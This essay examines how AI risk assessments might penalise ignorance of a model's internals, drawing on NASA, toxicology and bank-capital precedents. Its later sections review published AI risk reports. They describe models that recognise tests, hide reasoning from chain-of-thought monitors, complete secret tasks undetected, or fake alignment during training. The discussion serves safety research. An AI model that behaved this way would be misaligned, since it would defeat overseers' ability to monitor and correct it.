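*Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that NASA's managers initially put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A retrospective NASA study put the chance at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Orr (2015) cites a slightly lower figure from NASA's published analysis, 1 in 12 for the first flight.

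If these figures from the newspaper report are right, NASA should have expected about 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights. The chance of having no more than one was about 25%, so the record of those flights is consistent with the study, though it makes the managers' estimate hard to believe.

Adding a margin of four times the known risk would have raised that estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, still more than a thousand times too low. The same margin would have raised the engineers' estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, about half the retrospective figure. Benjamin and colleagues warn that their margins apply only to a full assessment whose known risks match experience with similar systems. An AI developer's estimate would rarely meet that condition.

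By the end of the programme, NASA's assessments were much closer to the record. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a risk of 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. They note that this is consistent with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The comparison makes the assessment look a little better than it should, because the record includes early flights that were far more dangerous than the late ones the assessment describes. NASA had also identified some of the main dangers only after two fatal accidents.

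Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk of a new launch system typically halves after about 40 flights, as its makers find and correct the causes of failures. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk instead fell in steps, mostly after accidents, and hardly changed during the first 25 flights. NASA had not learned what to fix from successful flights alone, and those flights may even have encouraged overconfidence.

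The risk could also rise. To comply with a government directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, which raised the estimated risk of losing the crew by about 80%. A long record of safe flights supports a lower margin only if the system stays the same. AI developers replace or retrain their models every few months, so they would often have to raise the margin again after an earlier version's record had lowered it.

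### Chemicals and the factor of 100

In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a rule for chemicals in food. Toxicologists find the highest dose that does no observed harm to animals and divide it by 100. If rats tolerate up to 50 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day, people may consume up to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

Toxicologists later divided the 100 into a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. Guidance that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2005 divides each 10 again. One part covers kinetics, meaning how much of the chemical reaches the vulnerable tissue and how long it stays there. The other covers dynamics, meaning how strongly the tissue reacts. The default values are

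4.0 × 2.5 × 3.16 × 3.16 ≈ 100

where the first two numbers are for kinetics and dynamics between species, and the last two are for kinetics and dynamics among people.

Researchers can replace any of these four defaults with a measurement. Suppose they find that the same dose puts only 1.5 times as much of the chemical in a person's blood as in a rat's. The 4.0 becomes 1.5, the overall factor falls from 100 to 37.5, and the permitted dose rises from 0.5 to 1.33 milligrams per kilogram. The other three defaults stay, because measuring how the body absorbs and removes a chemical gives no information about how sensitive the tissue is.

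A measurement has to concern the process that causes the harm. If the liver turns a harmless chemical into a poisonous one, researchers need to measure the poison. Data on the original chemical could be accurate and still lead them to the wrong factor.

Measurements can also raise part of an uncertainty factor. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses 3.16 as the default for all four parts. It assessed boron in 2004 because high doses harm the unborn young of rats. It compared how quickly pregnant rats and pregnant women remove boron from their bodies and obtained 3.3 for kinetics between species, slightly more than the default. Data on differences in kidney function among pregnant women gave 2.0 for another part, so the overall factor still fell from 100 to 66.

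Such replacements have been possible for decades, but regulators still use the defaults for most chemicals. In a 2017 review of the method, Bhat, Meek and colleagues analysed just over 100 case studies from regulators around the world and from published research. These included proposals as well as uses, so the total does not show how often regulators accepted the data. The review found that doubts about the quality of the data, and about the computer models used to interpret them, were a common obstacle. The EPA did not publish its own detailed guidance on replacing defaults until 2014, nine years after the WHO.

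The original 100 was a judgement, but later evidence partly supports its parts. Larger animals generally remove chemicals more slowly for their size, by a factor roughly proportional to the fourth root of body weight. A 70-kilogram person weighs 280 times as much as a 250-gram rat, and the fourth root of 280 is about 4.1, close to the default of 4.0. For a 30-gram mouse the figure is about 7, so the default may be too low when the evidence comes from mice. In 2014 the WHO published a method for replacing the fixed factors with probability distributions, which lets assessors state what share of people a dose protects and how confident they are.

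### Applying these schemes to AI

None of the numbers can be copied directly into an AI risk estimate. The 1.35 applies to a material's strength and the 100 to a dose, and neither is a multiple of risk. If a building's earthquake resistance falls in proportion to its strength and k is 3, dividing the strength by 1.35 raises the estimated yearly chance of collapse by a factor of about 2.5.

NASA's margins do apply to probabilities, but they come from much larger risks than those AI developers claim. Even the largest margin would raise a claimed risk of one in a million to only 1 in 100,000. In the earlier AI example, a 5% doubt about the developer's argument raised the same claim to about 50 times that risk. A multiplier adds less to the estimate when the developer claims a smaller risk, even though the reason for doubting the claim may be just as strong.

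Dividing ignorance into parts is more useful. A reviewer of an AI model could set one charge for the chance that the tests don't resemble real use, another for the chance that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and a third for how badly it might behave if the safety argument is wrong. A finding about the model's internals would then replace only the charge for the part it measured. The reviewer would also have to accept findings that increase a charge, as the EPA did with boron. If developers could submit only favourable measurements, the average charge would be too low.

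The Eurocode studies also give a reason not to remove the whole charge after a thorough inspection. An engineer who knows everything about a building must still rely on imperfect formulas to predict how it will behave. AI researchers have far less theory than structural engineers, so more of the uncertainty about a model would probably remain after an inspection.

NASA used failed launches to calibrate its margin. AI developers cannot do the same with past catastrophes, but they could start with smaller failures. Before each release, a developer could record how often it expects the model to give harmful medical advice, say, and later compare this with the actual rate in use. If the actual rate was typically three times the forecast, the reviewer could add a margin of twice the forecast next time. This would improve estimates of common failures and show whether developers tend to be overconfident,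 but it would be much weaker evidence about a harm that has never happened.

Another difference is that engineers know what to inspect. They know from mechanics that the steel bars in a column affect its resistance to an earthquake and that the paint doesn't, so they can define full knowledge as a set number of tests on specific parts. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so a developer could label a million features and still not have examined the one that matters.

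Finally, concrete has the same strength whether or not an engineer is testing it, and a rat's kidneys work the same way outside an experiment as in one. In the formula that Romão and colleagues used, the charge shrinks with the square root of the number of tests because every test gives a true measurement. An AI model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so running more such tests need not reduce the charge. A knowledge level for an AI model would therefore need to depend on how often the same inspection finds planted flaws, including in models trained to hide them, rather than on how many tests the developer has run.

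## How AI safety frameworks and published risk reports treat opacity

Frontier AI has no equivalent of Eurocode's table of confidence factors. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that no engineering standard specifies how much safety work is enough, so developers have to decide for themselves. They have methods for recording doubts about a safety case. Since October 2025, Anthropic has also published risk reports in which it explains how far it relied on evidence about its models' internals.

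### Doubts that block a claim

Assurance 2.0, the method behind the earlier rule for adding up doubts, has three stages. The developer first builds a positive case, in which evidence supports small claims that combine into larger ones. Critics then look for reasons to doubt parts of the case and record them as defeaters. Finally, the developer lists the doubts that remain, and a decision maker judges whether they are small enough to accept.

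A defeater can be a reason to think a claim is false, a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, or a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if sound, supports the claim. Opacity often leads to the third kind. For example, a reviewer may accept that a model failed every hacking test but doubt that it lacks the skill.

Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every larger claim that depends on it, including the claim that the model is safe to release. The method therefore cannot lower confidence only slightly to reflect a small gap in understanding. The developer has to answer the objection, change the system or the argument, or persuade the decision maker to accept the doubt as a residual risk.

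*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies this to an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet, so for these the paper's illustrative argument relies on the claim that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. That allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

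This claim could be wrong for two obvious reasons. Attackers try to avoid detection, and a company that has rehearsed its emergency procedure may not follow it when a shutdown would be expensive. If the decision maker accepts the doubt about detection as a residual risk, someone must estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it would do. But the attack is new by definition, so nobody can describe it well enough to estimate either.

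This part of the case rests on three judgements about evidence and four assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion. The paper then gave each of the seven an illustrative confidence level, such as 60% that the developer would detect every new kind of attack within a day. Multiplying the seven levels gave a total confidence of 20%. Adding up the doubts, a more cautious method, gave more than 100% doubt, so the guaranteed minimum confidence was zero.

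For this part alone to reach 95%, each of its seven components would need to reach about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. In a case with 50 components, each would need to reach about 99.9%. Few of the inputs could meet that standard, because many are judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

The arithmetic has other problems. Every extra claim with any doubt lowers the total, so a developer who states ten assumptions gets a lower figure than one who leaves them unstated. Multiplication also treats the components as independent, although detection, revision and shutdown may depend on the same team and budget. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who set out the method, advise using the totals only to compare versions of an argument. In an interview study that the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of numerical confidence and only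 one had a positive view.

To help account for opacity, an assessor could still compare the total with and without the evidence about a model's internals, and check whether that evidence improves one of the weakest components or one that was already strong.

### Asking language models for the probabilities

The inputs usually come from expert judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each copy had a role, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

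The researchers first tried the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were more accurate than the site's human forecasts. The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyberattack case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 66% for the chance that evaluators under pressure would design biased tests. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that a model would scheme and get around the extra training that testers use to bring out its abilities.

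Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. The figures are therefore reproducible, as the researchers intended, but they could still be wrong, because fifty copies of one model have the same training and can all make the same mistake. The forecasting questions also had known answers, while nobody has recorded how often doubts like these turn out to be justified.

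The 19% figure is especially hard to rely on because it concerns what a model might do covertly, and the procedure doesn't examine any model's internals. In the earlier worked case, a reviewer who put the doubt about the developer's argument at 19% instead of 5% would estimate the overall risk at about 19 in 10,000 instead of about 5 in 10,000.

### A register of what the decision maker does not understand

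A safety case can be well argued even if the person who approves it doesn't understand it, especially if an AI system wrote much of it. In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues proposed a way to check the approver's understanding. The decision maker states in writing that they understand the case well enough for the decision, and supports that claim by passing tests. These include explaining the argument without notes, predicting which claims would weaken if a piece of evidence failed, and finding an error that an expert has planted in the case. The planted error would help measure how easily a convincing but false explanation gets past a reviewer. The team has not yet tried the tests.

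The statement includes a register of what the decision maker doesn't understand. For each item, the decision maker records how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on that understanding. If it doesn't, the gap is "felicitous ignorance" and needs no action. If it does, the decision maker must fill the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or refuse to decide.

Four researchers tried this for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. The table gives some of their entries.

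| Item | How well understood | Decision depends on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal architecture of Gemini 2.5 | Its role only | No | Record it, take no action |
| All the ways the coding agent might misbehave | Partly | Yes | Rely on an argument that limits the harm from any failure |
| How well the oversight controls perform | Their role only | Yes | Resolve it, justify relying on others, or do not decide |
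| Where the safety target of 1 in 10,000 came from | Not at all | Yes | Resolve it, justify relying on others, or do not decide |

The first entry gives opacity no weight. The researcher who made it qualified it with "if I understand correctly", but there is a good argument for giving opacity no weight here. The company checks the agent's code before using it, and its robots have physical safeguards that work the same way whoever wrote the code. If an emergency stop limits the harm from any software fault to a minor injury, learning how Gemini works would not change the estimate of serious injuries.

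The second entry makes the first harder to defend. An assessor can't list all the ways the agent might misbehave, partly because nobody knows how its internal computation produces its behaviour. The register therefore treats what may be the same ignorance as harmless in one row and important in the next. This distinction depends on the claim that the safeguards work whatever the agent does, which is plausible for an emergency stop but less so for code review, since a capable agent might write a fault that reviewers miss. Barrett and colleagues themselves warn that an agent inside a company could interfere with the safety case or the people reviewing it.

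The team in the trial had also planned to decide whether to deploy the agent, but after finding serious defeaters they considered only the less risky question of whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Ignorance that is acceptable for that decision may be too great for deployment. The register makes this ignorance visible, but it has no rule for how much any entry should raise the upper bound, so two reviewers with identical registers could state very different risks.

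### General allowances for uncertainty

Other frameworks allow for uncertainty without treating opacity separately. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The code's examples include tests that fail to bring out all of a model's abilities, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer could count ignorance of the mechanism as uncertainty about the assessment, but the code doesn't list it separately or fix the size of the margin.

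*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, place each likelihood in a band, and record their evidence and assumptions. Ignorance of the mechanism can affect each likelihood through the assessors' judgement. The same is true of models of AI-assisted attacks that multiply expert estimates for successive steps. If two experts both gave a step a 10% chance, one based on a well-understood mechanism and the other on a guess, the product would be the same.

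An assessor could apply the formula for argument doubt to each step, so that readers can see how much a finding about the model's internals lowered the estimate.

### Anthropic's pilot report

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions could contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. The company rated this risk "very low" but not completely negligible. It argued that the model was unreliable on tasks that take more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

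All three arguments depended on the model's behaviour. Anthropic states that it did not use interpretability or other tools based on the model's internals "in any significant way". It hoped to use them in later assessments because it expected them to protect better against a model that deliberately undermines its tests.

Anthropic partly relied on experience with earlier models in place of knowledge of the mechanism. When discussing whether the model might be pretending to be unreliable, Anthropic said that it would have been somewhat more concerned, and would have wanted more evidence from the model's internals, if it had not already released similar models. This is a reasonable use of a track record, but it provides less reassurance about a model that differs more from its predecessors.

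The company gave no probability because its staff did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one. A verbal rating avoids false precision, but readers cannot see any opacity penalty in it. If better knowledge of the model's internals lowered the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the rating might be "very low" before and after.

### The objection about unseen reasoning

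Anthropic gave the unredacted report to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about what the model could do without writing anything down.

Models like Claude Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before answering, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intent. Anthropic argued that a complicated deception would require written reasoning, which would reveal it. METR replied that a model might do simpler things, such as recognising a test or avoiding mention of a goal, without reasoning in steps. METR called this "instinctual" reasoning and thought that training could teach it.

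Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. Such pressure is a concern because it could teach a model to leave harmful thoughts out of its written reasoning, which would make the model look safer to anyone who reads that reasoning. Anthropic revised parts of the report and said it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models.

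METR says the possibility of unseen reasoning slightly reduced its confidence in the report's conclusion. This is a rare published example of an opacity penalty, though METR didn't put a number on it. The penalty was small because METR doubted that unseen reasoning would lead to significant sabotage and thought such reasoning unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and the record of earlier models.

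METR also questioned how much reassurance Anthropic should take from its success at finding planted flaws. METR was not surprised that auditors had caught behaviours so broad, common and easy to trigger. That success was little evidence of whether they would catch a rare or sophisticated flaw.

### What several person-weeks of interpretability could find

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk and mostly analyses Claude Opus 4.6. The company rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and the risk from the development of new chemical or biological weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty". "Substantial uncertainty" is a rough statement of bounds, since it means the true risk could be well above the central judgement.

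The February report is more explicit about opacity than the pilot. Anthropic says it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement by studying a model in isolation. It compares this to neuroscience, where researchers cannot yet rule out that a person is deceiving someone. Anthropic therefore combined evidence from the model's training, abilities, behaviour in tests and similarity to earlier models.

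This time the evidence included the model's internals. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation, partly by hand and partly with AI agents. The company also ran most of its important evaluations with and without suppressing the features that might lead the model to classify its situation as a test.

Anthropic judged that the investigation would probably have found a misaligned goal that was active in many contexts. It did not think the same of misbehaviour that appears only in contexts the researchers hadn't studied. This limits how much the company can lower its risk estimate when the investigation finds nothing. Suppose a reviewer gives a 1% probability to a goal that is active almost everywhere and a 4% probability to a flaw that appears only in rare contexts. If the investigation would find the broad goal 80% of the time and the rare flaw 20%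 of the time, finding nothing lowers these probabilities to about 0.2% and 3.3%. The total falls only from 5% to about 3.5%.

In its risk report, Anthropic assumes that Claude Opus 4.6 may have rare forms of misalignment that nobody has discovered, and relies on monitoring and security to contain them. But its estimates of what its investigation would catch are judgements rather than measured detection rates. Anthropic says its auditing methods together caught at least the large majority of the planted flaws it studied, but those exercises used weaker models, and it had not fully repeated them on its most capable ones.

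One of those exercises also shows why false alarms matter. Anthropic's staff reviewed four models that had learned to misbehave through realistic changes to their training, and found highly concerning deception in all of them. They also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four comparison models. The automated audit still ranked each altered model as less well aligned than its comparison. But if the reviewers had counted any concerning behaviour as an alarm, every model would have raised one, and the alarms would not have helped to identify the altered models. The assessor therefore needs to decide in advance how serious a finding must be to count as an alarm.

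### The argument from limited opaque reasoning

A second part of the February report addresses opacity by arguing that the model can do only limited reasoning out of sight. Anthropic accepts that models often leave important information out of their written reasoning, but says a model can't use what it leaves out for long step-by-step thinking. Hidden reasoning has to happen in the internal calculation that produces each piece of text, which limits how sophisticated it can be, so a complex plan should leave traces in the text.

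The company checked whether the model's written reasoning contained a hidden code. It replaced the reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. If the exact wording had carried hidden information, paraphrasing should have destroyed some of it. The test covered only mathematics. The company expects the result to hold more widely but has not shown that it does.

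Another finding counts against the argument. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on some problems when it received meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3", in place of its reasoning. It could apparently use the extra processing time for calculations unrelated to the visible text. Anthropic thinks these calculations happen mostly side by side instead of building on one another, so they are a much weaker form of reasoning than written steps.

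Anthropic also tested whether the model could complete a secret task while appearing to work on another. When told to try, it succeeded undetected 18% of the time when a monitor could see its reasoning, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. If attempts are independent, a model with an 18% success rate would succeed undetected three times in a row about 0.6% of the time. The result is reassuring about a long campaign of sabotage but much less so about a single act. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this task, so its true ability could be higher. At a 50% success rate, it would succeed undetected three times in a row one time in eight.

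METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR mainly doubted whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, since the model might have recognised that it was being tested. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the tests had missed, which suggested that they might have missed others.

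METR said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against frequent trouble but weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. If it covered six weeks, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of major incidents at one every two weeks. The record also provides little reassurance about a model waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm.

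### Attempting harm and succeeding

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to certain customers. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It described the model as the best aligned that Anthropic had released, but the model was also better at getting around restrictions, and staff gave it more independence. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model had actively hidden what they were doing.

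Anthropic also gave less weight to the argument from earlier models, because the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. The company had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors made this model dangerous, but said the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable models.

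The update divides the risk into two parts. A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds, so

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Anthropic estimates the first part from evidence about the model's alignment and the second from evidence about monitoring and security. This makes it easier to see which estimate a finding about the model's internals could change. For example, evidence that the model has no hidden goal lowers the estimated probability of an attempt but does not strengthen weak security.

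The two parts are not fully independent, because both use tests of the model's covert capabilities, meaning its ability to act without detection. A model that is better at hiding than its tests suggest could conceal bad intentions from the alignment assessment and also get past the monitors. Suppose each probability is 1% if the tests are right, which gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests underestimate the model, and that both probabilities would then be 10%. The overall risk is

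0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 in 10,000. Someone who averaged each part separately and then multiplied would get only about 4 in 10,000. Dividing a risk into parts can therefore make an estimate too low if the parts share a doubt.

Anthropic also lists ways a model could become misaligned and says which of them monitoring the training data could detect. One it couldn't detect is deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately behaves well during training while its harmful reasoning stays hidden. No amount of harmless-looking data can rule this out, because a deceptive model would produce the same data.

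Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low". The company judged that its arguments still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating to allow for uncertainty. Much of the case again depended on a claim about covert capabilities. The company attributed the change to incidents, not to the opacity of the models as such.

The reasoning is still close to the formula for argument doubt. An unexpected incident is evidence that a company's safety arguments are less reliable than it thought, even if it can't identify the faulty step. In the earlier worked case, doubling the doubt about the argument would nearly double the overall risk, even though the argument's own estimate would stay at one in a million. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" is also an increase, but its size isn't stated, so an outsider can't tell whether it was large enough.

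### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In its 2025 safety case on scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge, Google DeepMind instead argued that its model could not cause severe harm in this way because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. If that were well established, nobody would need to know whether the model had a hidden goal. But like other inability arguments, this one depended on behavioural tests having brought out the model's full ability.

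Barrett and colleagues examined this case for their fictional robotics company and concluded that it couldn't support the company's decision. The tests only weakly supported the claims about real use. On two of five stealth tasks, the comparison between the model and people could reverse because the human results were so noisy. The stealth and awareness tests also used the same general method, so one weakness could undermine both.

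The case also applied only to use inside Google. It was partly an argument about control, because it assumed that Google's own staff and systems would oversee the model. Barrett and colleagues point out that a customer would not get that oversight with the model. The reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while the fictional company wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. Google could therefore tolerate not knowing the mechanism, while a customer who knew just as little might need to add safeguards or state a higher risk.

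OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company would use safety cases and review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. In earlier evaluations, OpenAI also supplied information that outsiders could not get by testing. METR asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions about GPT-5, and later sent a similar list to Anthropic. The Anthropic list covers whether the model does unusually large amounts of computation between visible pieces of text, and whether training ever penalized it for writing about deception.

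Such answers can narrow the uncertainty without explaining the mechanism, because they rule out known reasons the written reasoning might mislead. But the reviewer has to trust the developer's answers. METR tried to check Anthropic's by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

### Models that reason without writing it down

A model's written reasoning gives an assessor partial information about how the model reaches its answers, but that information is becoming less useful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the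 model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training.

These findings affect two assumptions. The first is that a model must write down a complex plan in order to make it, and the second is that it will write honestly when it does. A developer can partly protect the second by not punishing models for what they write, as Anthropic tried to do after METR's questions, but this would not protect the first. If unwritten reasoning improves with pretraining, a more capable model will probably also be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

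The argument from limited opaque reasoning could therefore fail suddenly. Suppose a kind of sabotage takes ten steps of planning. A model that can plan only five steps without writing them down has to write out some of the plan, which gives a monitor a chance to catch it. A successor that can plan all ten steps this way may write down none of the plan. The monitor would still be as good at reading text as before, and its record with the earlier model would look excellent.

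Anthropic said in its pilot report that models in the relatively near future might be able to undermine many of its assessments and safeguards. The UK institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so a developer can't switch to interpretability and keep the same upper bound on risk. A developer whose estimate depends on reading a model's reasoning should measure what each new model can do without visible reasoning, and raise the bound if the model could plan the harm unseen. The developer can lower the bound again by restricting what the model can access, or by showing that another method finds hidden plans at a known rate.

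## Whether a penalty would reward understanding or its appearance

If explaining a model lowers its stated risk, the developer may be able to release it sooner or with fewer restrictions, and a false explanation is usually easier to produce than a true one. Banks and aircraft makers have faced similar incentives for decades, and their record gives some idea of what an opacity penalty would do.

### The developer's choice

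Suppose that removing the penalty is worth V to a developer. Real understanding costs C, and a superficial explanation costs a smaller amount, c. An audit exposes a superficial explanation with probability q, and the developer then loses the relief and pays a fine, S. If a real explanation always passes the audit, it gains the developer V − C. A superficial one gains, on average,

(1 − q) × V − q × S − c

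Real work therefore pays better when

q × (V + S) > C − c

Let V be 100, C be 60 and c be 5, in millions of dollars. The developer gains 40 from real understanding and 95 from a superficial explanation that nobody checks. Real work pays better only if q exceeds 55% without a fine, or 27.5% with a fine of 100.

Understanding a large model may cost more than the relief is worth, or be impossible. If C is 150, an honest developer accepts the penalty and states the higher risk. The penalty then produces no research, though the stated risk still reflects the developer's ignorance. A less honest developer now compares the superficial explanation with a gain of zero instead of 40, so the superficial explanation is tempting unless q × (V + S) exceeds V − c. For that, q must be above 95% without a fine, or above 47.5% with a fine of 100. Audits therefore have to be most reliable when real understanding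 is hardest to get. A developer that has spent 60 on failed research faces the same temptation, because it can't get the money back.

Raising the fine helps only up to a point, because auditors also reject some real explanations by mistake. If they reject one in ten and the fine is 100, the expected gain from real work falls from 40 to 20. With a fine of 300 it falls to zero, and an honest developer has no reason to submit anything.

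These calculations assume that the developer knows which kind of explanation it has. But researchers have believed explanations that turned out to fit random networks just as well. A fine does not deter an honest mistake like this, which only a better test would catch.

### When banks measured their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the older rules, an unsecured loan of €100 to a company needed €8 of capital, however safe the company was. In 2007, under an international agreement called Basel II, Germany gave banks the option of using their own statistical models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant less capital. At an estimate of 0.38%, the same loan needed about €5.20. A bank qualified only if it had used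 its models internally for at least three years and a supervisor had approved them.

Later Basel rules for banks' trading desks contain something closer to an opacity penalty. A bank can include a source of risk in its model only if it has enough real market prices for it, at least 24 a year. Otherwise, the bank must hold capital against a stress scenario for that source. Passing the test depends on how many prices the bank has, not on how persuasively it explains the risk. The German evidence concerns ordinary loans, so it doesn't show how well this charge works.

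Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimates with what happened to the loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the model-based rules. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others, though it reported estimates for both. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year when only one of the banks would save capital by reporting a low figure.

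When two banks estimated the same company's chance of default, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower at the bank whose capital depended on them. Behn and colleagues also sorted the loans under the model-based rules by reported default probability and compared the estimates with actual defaults.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults compared with reported | Capital per €100, using reported figures | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
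|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. The gap was widest for the loans that looked safest, where a small cut in the estimated default rate saved the most capital.

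Several findings suggest that incentives caused much of this. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities for the same company in the same year. Banks also charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the model-based rules and 7.9% on their other loans, as if they knew that the loans under the model-based rules were at least as risky. The interest rates come from a much smaller sample, and Behn and colleagues had to infer them from other data.

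When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have simply lowered their numbers once a model was approved. The gap was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left unfavourable judgements about borrowers out of the models' inputs. They also consider an explanation that requires no dishonesty. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company may offer it the best terms and win its business, so the bank accumulates loans whose risk its model underestimates.

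AI developers could produce the same bias by choosing among methods. Suppose a developer examines a flawed model with ten interpretability methods, each with an independent 10% chance of making the model look sound. The chance that at least one does is 65%. If the developer submits only the most reassuring result, the reviewer sees a clean result from a method that appears 90% reliable. Requiring developers to register their methods in advance and report every result would prevent this.

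Some evidence suggests that the banks' models contained real knowledge. Behn and colleagues found that the models under the new rules were better than the banks' other models at predicting which borrowers would default. But supervisors approved the better models first, so this doesn't show that the prospect of relief improved them. A model can also rank borrowers correctly while understating the risk of every one. Similarly, an explanation of an AI model might correctly identify the most dangerous prompts and still lead to an upper bound on risk that is far too low. The measurements that reduced the safety factor for boron in toxicology are a clearer example of relief based on real knowledge, but the record doesn't show whether the prospect of relief prompted the research.

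Behn and colleagues could expose the banks' errors because they had more than 230,000 observations of loans under the new rules, and 2 to 3% of those loans defaulted each year. Nobody could check estimates of AI catastrophes this way.

### Safety cases as paperwork

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel that escaped during air-to-air refuelling reached a hot pipe. The aircraft type had a safety case, which was supposed to find such dangers. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not done so.

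BAE Systems, the main contractor, did the first two phases of the safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE's staff gave the impression at handover meetings that they had finished. The ministry's team later classified the fire hazard as tolerable, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

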